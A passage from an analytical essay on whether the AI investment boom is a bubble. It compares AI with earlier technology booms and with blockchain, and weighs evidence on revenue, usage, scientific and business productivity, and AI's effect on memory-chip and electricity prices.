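Unused telecoms fibre lay in the ground for years and pushed down prices the whole time. Chips have a shorter life, so a surplus would shrink within a few years if companies stopped replacing them. Prices might then recover sooner than they did in telecoms, but a crash would leave less for the public to use.

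### Counting earlier booms

Comparing AI with a handful of famous crashes is a bad way to estimate its chances, because people remember the booms that ended badly. Several researchers have tried to count booms more systematically.

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch examined 88 technologies from a period of about 150 years for *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). They deliberately included technologies that never produced a bubble, since a list made up only of bubbles cannot show what set them apart. They found that four things made a bubble more likely:

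- uncertainty about how the technology will make money, and for whom;
- "pure plays", companies whose shares are a bet on that technology alone;
- inexperienced investors who are able to buy those shares;
- a good story, which leads many people to believe the same thing at the same time.

Radio had all four in the 1920s. Nobody knew how broadcasting would pay for itself, and the public could buy shares in the Radio Corporation of America. Those shares lost more than 95% of their value after the 1929 crash. In October 2025, Goldfarb told Wired that AI scored eight on the test's zero-to-eight scale.

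Including technologies that had no bubble addresses selection bias, but hindsight is still a problem. A researcher who knows that radio shares collapsed may see more uncertainty in 1925 than people saw at the time. Goldfarb and Kirsch also drew the four factors from the same history they used to test them, so the factors need to be tested on later technologies, and AI is one of the first. A high score is a warning only about share prices, since radio became one of the most important inventions of the century even though its shares collapsed.

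*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a 2018 study in which Alina Sorescu and colleagues examined 51 major innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and found that 37 led to bubbles. Major innovations may be the right comparison for AI, but researchers can identify them only after they have succeeded, so the study is of little help in estimating the odds of outright failure.

William Gildea's count of past booms is the largest and the closest to AI's situation. Gildea looked at nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms in which companies had to build something physical, such as British bicycle factories in the 1890s and American nuclear power stations in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, according to *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026), an article for the newsletter Exponential View. In those busts, share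 prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of the peak.

The 58% is the median fall among the busts, so if three-quarters of booms ended in a bust, only about three in eight booms, not three in four, led to a fall of at least 58%. The figure also measures losses from the peak, and most investors had bought earlier at lower prices.

A large sample doesn't remove selection bias either. Historians are more likely to have recorded an expansion as a boom if it ended dramatically, and share prices survive for only some companies. Many of the 200 booms also overlapped, and ten technologies that crashed together in 1929 or 2000 would provide much less evidence than ten separate crashes. The count is still more informative than the usual two or three examples. Three in four of the recorded booms ended in a bust, so the bias would have to be very large for busts to be unlikely.

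Deutsche Bank researchers studied 19 technological revolutions over 200 years and considered seven of them, all in information technology, comparable with AI. In those seven, the relevant shares peaked relative to the wider market a median of 5.42 years after the technology went on sale, and about half of the median gain had gone by the tenth year. CFi.CN's *200年股市研究警示* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site, reports that the bank counts from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which would put the peak in spring 2028. Three of the bank's five warning signs had already appeared.

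The date is much less certain than "5.42 years" suggests. The median of seven cases is the fourth longest, and choosing a different seven or a different starting point could move the date by years. Counting from June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to an earlier model, GPT-3, would put the peak in November 2025. The bank's researchers could also identify the historical peaks only in hindsight. During a boom, prices repeatedly reach new highs and then dip, and investors can't tell which high will be the last.

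### What companies must expect to earn

Wachter and Wachter avoid choosing historical cases altogether. They ask what the companies must believe about AI if their spending makes sense.

A sensible company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover the investors' required return and the loss of value as the equipment ages. In the simplest version of the model, with no further breakthroughs expected, this gives:

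*α* (*z* / *K*)^(1 − *α*) = *r* + *δ*

Here *K* is the amount of capital, such as chips and buildings, and *z* is productivity. *α* measures how much of output depends on capital, *r* is the required return, and *δ* is the share of the capital's value lost each year. If *r* is 10% and *δ* is 20%, the last dollar of equipment has to earn 30 cents a year.

Since *α*, *r* and *δ* stay the same, the ratio of *z* to *K* must too, so a company that expects productivity to double wants twice as much capital. Wachter and Wachter start with the rise in investment and work out the rise in productivity that would justify it. The investment they project up to 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. A company with $100 billion of capital would then want $270 billion, and would have to spend $170 billion on top of replacing what wears out.

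On its own, that jump would add about 5 percentage points to American economic growth between 2026 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. The extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, and AI's share of the economy ranges from 8% to 39%. For comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

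Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% to represent as much uncertainty as possible, rather than estimating it from data, and most of the distance between 5 and 58 comes from that choice. The starting figure is also uncertain. No company had issued formal guidance for its 2027 spending, so they built up a total of $1.09 trillion from contracts and other disclosures.

A bigger difficulty is that the model assumes the companies' judgement is sound. An economist in 1845 could have used the same reasoning to estimate from railway spending how much revenue investors expected, but they got only about a quarter of it. The method is useful for showing what must happen for the spending to pay off, but it can't show that the companies are right to expect it.

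The companies might also be spending to protect their existing businesses, a motive the model leaves out. If Microsoft fears losing its customers to Google, it may build a data centre that it expects to lose money, because falling behind would cost more. Deutsche Bank's researchers think Microsoft, Amazon and Google could find it hard to stop for this reason, even if returns fell. In that case, the companies expect to earn less from AI than their spending suggests.

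### Revenue and the growth that committed projects need

Warren and Gildea find that AI shares two features with the booms that went bust. Investors can buy stock in companies that do little except AI, such as CoreWeave, which listed in 2025. Outsiders are also paying for much of the construction, often with debt.

The important difference from past busts is that AI infrastructure already has paying customers. Companies in those busts usually built before anyone was paying, as the Northern Pacific railway did. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, counting a share of the original investment as part of that cost. Storm, by contrast, argues that revenue will never catch up with the $5 trillion that companies plan to invest between 2026 and 2030.

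Both could be right, because the 143% leaves out data centres that are still under construction. To cover the ones that companies have committed to for the next two years, Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year. That means multiplying it by about 2.7 in two years (the match with Wachter and Wachter's productivity figure is a coincidence). If "cover" means breaking even exactly, the yearly cost will almost quadruple over the same period, and slower growth would soon leave a gap:

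| Revenue growth per year | Share of yearly cost covered after two years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 54% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 64% | 100% |
| 100% | 149% |

Growth of 64% would be extraordinary in most industries, but the spending itself rose 69% in 2025 and was on course to nearly double in 2026. Even growth of 40% a year, about as fast as total telecoms traffic grew between 1997 and 2001, would leave the owners more than a quarter short.

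Much of cloud companies' AI revenue comes from AI developers that rent computers from them. Some of these developers pay part of the bill with money raised from investors, including their own suppliers. That revenue could disappear in a crash, just when the cloud companies needed it. Revenue from a business that uses AI to answer its customers' questions is much safer.

Companies can still cut back if revenue disappoints. Warren and Gildea point out that they can cancel undelivered chip orders, and Van Nieuwerburgh's central case already assumes that companies never finish about 43% of the planned capacity. A cloud company can run the finished half of a data centre, whereas a railway that stopped building halfway to the next town had nothing to sell. Rents and bond payments are harder to cancel. Those for Hyperion run until 2049, by which time Meta will probably have replaced the chips several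 times.

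## AI use compared with blockchain use

Data centre rent is a safe debt only if customers keep paying for what the computers do. Many critics doubt customers will, because they heard companies talk about blockchain in much the same way as AI.

### Who says AI is repeating the blockchain boom

People were comparing AI with blockchain within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In June 2023, Acheson (2023), a former head of research at CoinDesk, called the exuberance about AI misplaced, as it had been about blockchain, but expected both technologies to have real effects. Fortune (2024) also saw a resemblance in crime, as swindlers were using AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives, which hurt the whole industry's reputation.

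In *The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy*, the marketing lecturer Lipnickas (2025) makes the fullest case that the two booms are alike. In both, Lipnickas argues, executives promised a vague "transformation", rivals copied them for fear of missing out, and companies adopted the technology before finding a problem it suited. Companies tried using blockchain to track pet food ingredients. With AI, according to the version of the article in Asia Times, BuzzFeed's shares more than doubled when it announced AI-written quizzes, but the business kept struggling. The technology site CNET published AI-written articles full of errors. The payments company Klarna had a chatbot do the work of 700 customer-service staff, then began hiring people again as customers grew less satisfied.

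Klarna kept using the chatbot, though, and by late 2025 said it was doing the work of more than 850 people. Lipnickas's claim that about 90% of companies' blockchain systems had failed by mid-2019 is also doubtful. It looks like a garbled version of a Gartner forecast from July 2019 that 90% of such systems would need replacing by 2021.

The technology critic Zitron (2026) is harsher in *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble*. After a week at the Consumer Electronics Show, Zitron complained that companies were adding AI features buyers had never asked for, such as image generators in televisions.

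The organisers of the NEXT conference championed blockchain from 2016, then stopped writing about it in late 2022 without explaining why. In NEXT Insights' *We were wrong about blockchain. We’re making the same mistake with AI* (2026), they find AI's promises familiar but accept that AI has more real users and more economic value than blockchain.

Companies made vague promises about the internet too, so vague promises are weak evidence of whether a technology is useful. How people use it is better evidence.

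### Who uses each technology, and for what

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). More than 35 million people a week were using ChatGPT Work and Codex, its tools for office work and programming, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026).

Blockchains have far fewer active users than ChatGPT. a16z crypto's *State of Crypto 2025* estimated that 40 to 70 million people were actively using blockchains, or about 6% to 10% of the 716 million who owned tokens. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about the same time, 11 to 20 times as many. Both counts are rough because some people have several accounts or addresses, but a16z crypto invests in tokens, so it had little reason to underestimate blockchain use.

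More activity on a blockchain does not necessarily mean more people are using it. Francis (2026), in *Ethereum News*, reports that Ethereum lost 30% of its monthly active users in the second quarter of 2026 while handling a record volume of transactions. The remaining users, some of them presumably bots, must have made more transactions each, on average.

The Federal Reserve surveyed nearly 13,000 American adults in October 2025, which allows a comparison of AI and blockchain use among the same people. According to its *Banking* (2026), 10% had used or held cryptocurrency in the past year. Nine percent had held it as an investment, but only 2% had paid for something with it or sent it to friends or family. The share who had used or held it fell from 12% in 2021 to 7% in 2023 before partly recovering. Among people without bank accounts, 6% had used cryptocurrency for a transaction, which slightly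 supports the old promise that it would help people whom banks do not serve.

By contrast, the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* found that a quarter of workers had used generative AI in their jobs in the past month. About six in ten American adults have jobs, so these users make up around 15% of all adults, not counting students or people who use AI only at home.

Workers mostly use AI for ordinary tasks. According to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), the most common use was searching for information, which 37% mentioned. CBS News lists administrative tasks at 27%, data analysis at 21% and customer support at 12%.

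In *A.I. exploded in popularity because it's so easy to use*, the blockchain promoter Mougayar (2023) wrote that people associate the word "blockchain" with prices and "AI" with what its users are doing.

### Who pays, and whether they can resell

In February 2026, 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18, were paying consumers. OpenAI has since begun showing advertisements to some of the others. Popular AI apps do not always make money, so *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) ranks them by both use and revenue.

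People who pay for ChatGPT are buying a service, and they can't stockpile subscriptions to resell if the price rises. Speculators can do this with crypto tokens, which raises the price for anyone who needs the tokens to pay for cloud storage.

AI has plenty of speculators too, but they buy shares in the companies. When those shares rise, the companies can raise money more cheaply, and they spend some of it on free and discounted service. Speculators have therefore probably lowered prices for AI users, whereas on Ethereum they pushed up the fees that everyone else had to pay. The 1.2 billion figure is also partly a product of the boom, because some of those people would leave if they had to pay the full cost.

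### Whether one person can benefit alone

A student can ask a chatbot to explain an equation even if no one else uses it, while a shipping ledger like TradeLens needed much of the industry to join before it could be useful.

In TechFinitive's *AI should listen to the lessons of blockchain*, Andrej Hájek, who runs a digital consultancy, points out that blockchain needed banks, shippers, regulators and many others to switch at the same time. The more parties a project needs before it becomes useful, the less likely it is to succeed. If each company independently has an 80% chance of joining, the probability that all *n* join is 0.8^*n*. That is about 11% for ten companies, and about one in 800 for the 30 or so people and organisations that handled Maersk's refrigerated shipment. In practice, one large member can bring in others, and a network can be useful before everyone has joined, but the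 calculation shows why a good product may not be enough. Hájek thinks AI faces a similar problem inside companies, where a pilot can stall if the legal department will not approve it. He thinks companies are adopting AI anyway because they can see its value.

| Question | Generative AI | Tokens on open blockchains | Permissioned ledgers | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Subscribers, businesses, advertisers, and investors who cover losses | Mainly traders | Member companies | Holders, who give up the interest on the reserves |
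| Can one person benefit alone? | Yes | Yes, by trading; less often in other ways | Rarely | Savers can; payments need a willing recipient |
| Can the user resell at a profit? | No | Yes | Usually not | Hardly ever |

The answers to the last two questions largely predict whether speculators will displace users. A token gives traders a reason to arrive before the service works, because they need only other traders to buy from and sell to. If the service also depends on a whole industry joining, its practical users may take years to arrive. By then, traders have set the token's price and filled the space on the ledger. A chatbot is useful from the first day, and nobody gains by holding an unused subscription. Speculators can still harm AI's users, or anyone else who needs the same resources, but only indirectly, by bidding up the price of things like chips and electricity.

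### What scientists gain

Widespread use does not prove that AI is worth its cost. Scientists are a useful group to study because they use AI heavily and several research teams have asked them about the results.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 American and British scientists, an analysis of 15 million anonymous interactions with Google's Gemini, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, such as ones that predict the structure of proteins. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week (about 16% of a 45-hour week), most of which they put back into research.

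However, many of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Scientists also spent a lot of time checking AI output and reported a shift towards safer questions. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI was helping less in the laboratory. A chemist who can read papers twice as fast still has to wait for the experiment. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu likewise told Gamble (2026) that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well.

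The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, in research that Google led, and even experts can be wrong about whether AI saves them time. In early 2025, the research group METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved greatly since, and METR's later data pointed to a speed-up.

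In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how scientists used AI by classifying more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. In an accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But everyone in the sample had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were unlikely to be sceptics.

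Responses to a poll by the journal Nature were much less favourable. BizPac Review (2026) reports that only 23% of the 1,907 scientists who responded thought AI was having a positive effect on research, and 31% a negative one. Yet almost 60% believed they would fall behind without it. Aiken et al. (2026) cite another survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide were using AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of the American respondents expected the tools to improve the quality of their work.

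Lipnickas is therefore right that fear of missing out drives some of the adoption. A scientist who writes grant applications faster gains an advantage over rivals. If they all do the same, the funder has more applications to read but no more money to give. Each scientist can therefore save time while science as a whole gains much less.

### Business returns and national productivity

Some of the best evidence comes from a company where researchers could measure customer-support agents' output directly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents there as the company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. This company used AI to advise its agents, whereas Klarna, which had trouble in the same kind of work, had used it to replace them.

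The best-known disappointing result is that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It comes from a report that MIT's NANDA project published in August 2025, based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of 300 public projects. For AI tools built for a particular task, the report gives this breakdown:

| Stage | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Considered such a tool | 60% |
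| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Put it into successful use | 5% |

Most of the "95%" had never run a pilot. Among the organisations that had, one in four succeeded, which is still a poor record. About 40% of organisations had reached regular use of general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The sample was small, and the researchers did not choose it at random.

Broader surveys of companies are more reliable. Soto and colleagues observe that more American companies, especially large ones, are using AI, but that surveys suggest most use is shallow. One of the surveys they cite, by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, covered almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies were using AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and expected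 it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years.

National statistics do not show a clear effect either. Soto and colleagues divided the economy into industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were already making a large difference, the gap should have widened. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American output per hour had grown 2.1% from a year before, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years.

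A real benefit from AI could be hard to see in productivity statistics, as a rough calculation shows. In the Census Bureau's survey, a quarter of the people who had used AI at work in the past week said it saved them less than an hour, and 31% said one or two hours. CBS News reports that 15% said three hours and another 15% said four. If the average is two hours in a 40-hour week, or 5%, and a quarter of workers save that much, the total saving is 1.25% of all working hours. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary quarterly changes.

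The gain could also be smaller than that if workers use the spare time to go home earlier, or if the next stage of the work cannot keep up. If AI halves the time programmers spend writing code but the company takes as long as before to test it, customers do not get the new software any sooner. Soto and colleagues also point out that earlier general-purpose technologies took years to show up in productivity statistics, so the lack of a clear effect by 2026 does not rule out a large one later.

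### Whether organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect delays of this kind. They published the essay in November to announce a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and predict that it will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do.

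Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulations and safety risks. But they want researchers to ask which parts of drug testing could become faster, for instance through computer simulation.

Blockchain's supporters have also often blamed organisations for its limited use. Hájek recalls that about ten years ago Australian public bodies explored using blockchain for vehicle registers, driving licences and water management. Only one of those projects survived, and Hájek blames the cost of change more than the technology. If slow organisations can explain the limited use of both blockchain, which failed, and AI, which may succeed, that explanation needs further testing.

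One test of a technology's usefulness is whether people use it before their organisation is ready. In the MIT report, employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI accounts for work, although only about 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. Workers evidently found the tools useful before their employers had worked out what to do with them. TradeLens had no such following and could hardly have gained one, because a shipping clerk could do nothing with it alone.

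Capability still matters, as some of Kapoor and colleagues' evidence suggests. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Better organisation at a university would not have fixed those papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

NEXT Insights makes a similar distinction, based on which blockchain applications survived. Lending programs that automatically sell a borrower's collateral have lasted, for example, because software can check every condition they depend on. NEXT Insights predicts that AI will transform work that somebody can check against an objective standard, such as code that has to pass tests, and that people will keep decisions for which somebody must take responsibility, such as hiring or approving a loan. The second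 prediction is less convincing, because a person or company can be accountable for decisions without a human making each one. Banks already let software decide many loan applications and remain responsible for the results.

### Whether AI prices out other users

Traders on Ethereum displaced other people's work. The AI industry may be doing the same, most clearly with memory chips, even if its customers are buying AI to use it.

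AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Soto and colleagues describe this memory as a growing constraint on larger models. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and also dominate high-bandwidth memory. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If a factory moves a fifth of its silicon to high-bandwidth memory for AI, then for every 100 gigabytes of ordinary memory it used to make, it now makes 80, plus about 7 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

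Other customers then compete for the remaining supply. Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap computers for schools and hobbyists, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145 in December 2025 and to $205 two months later because of memory costs. Also in December, the American manufacturer Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers.

Higher memory prices, like gas fees, affect the cheapest uses most. If the price of memory triples, a $150 phone with $20 of memory costs $40 more to make, or 27% of its price. A $1,200 phone with $60 of memory costs $120 more, or 10%. A first-time smartphone buyer is in much the same position as the player who faced a $40 fee to make one move in a game.

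Unlike the space in Ethereum's capped blocks, however, the supply of memory can grow when prices rise. Manufacturers build more factories, although each takes two years or more. It is also harder to measure how much AI has displaced other buyers of memory. Halaburda and Obermeier could use Ethereum's difficulty bomb as a natural experiment, but nobody has found a comparable one in the memory market. The price rises show that other buyers are paying more, but not how much memory they have gone without.

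It is even harder to tell whether AI takes capital from other industries. AI companies received about half of the world's venture investment in 2025, but without the boom some of that money might never have gone to start-ups. Blockchain companies could be among those losing capital to AI. *A16z's crypto predictions aged like milk* (Tomlin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Andreessen Horowitz dropped "crypto" from the name of its flagship crypto fund and began calling it a "frontier" fund. The firm said it would continue to invest in crypto.

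There is little evidence that AI is drawing researchers out of other fields, but it seems to be changing what they study. Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41 million scientific papers and reported in Nature in January 2026 that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But AI-based research covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics, apparently because AI works best where data are already plentiful. Much of the AI-based work used older kinds of machine learning, so chatbots may have a different effect.

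Some AI researchers complain that large language models have crowded out other work in their field. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, said in 2024 that the models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and delayed progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years. The complaint looks weaker now that such models have mastered the early versions of Chollet's tests, but nobody can know what researchers would have found if more of them had worked on other approaches.

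The cost to electricity customers is easier to measure. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. For the year starting in June 2025, the price was about $270 per megawatt per day, up from $29 the year before. PJM's independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill, which the region's electricity customers share. However, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because the fixed costs of the grid were spread over more sales. That benefit lasts only while the grid has spare capacity.

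The queue for grid connections also attracts speculators. A developer can ask several utilities for power for the same project, or reserve power for a site that has no tenant and then try to sell the site to a cloud company. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13 gigawatts after it began making new data centres pay for most of the power they reserved, whether or not they used it.
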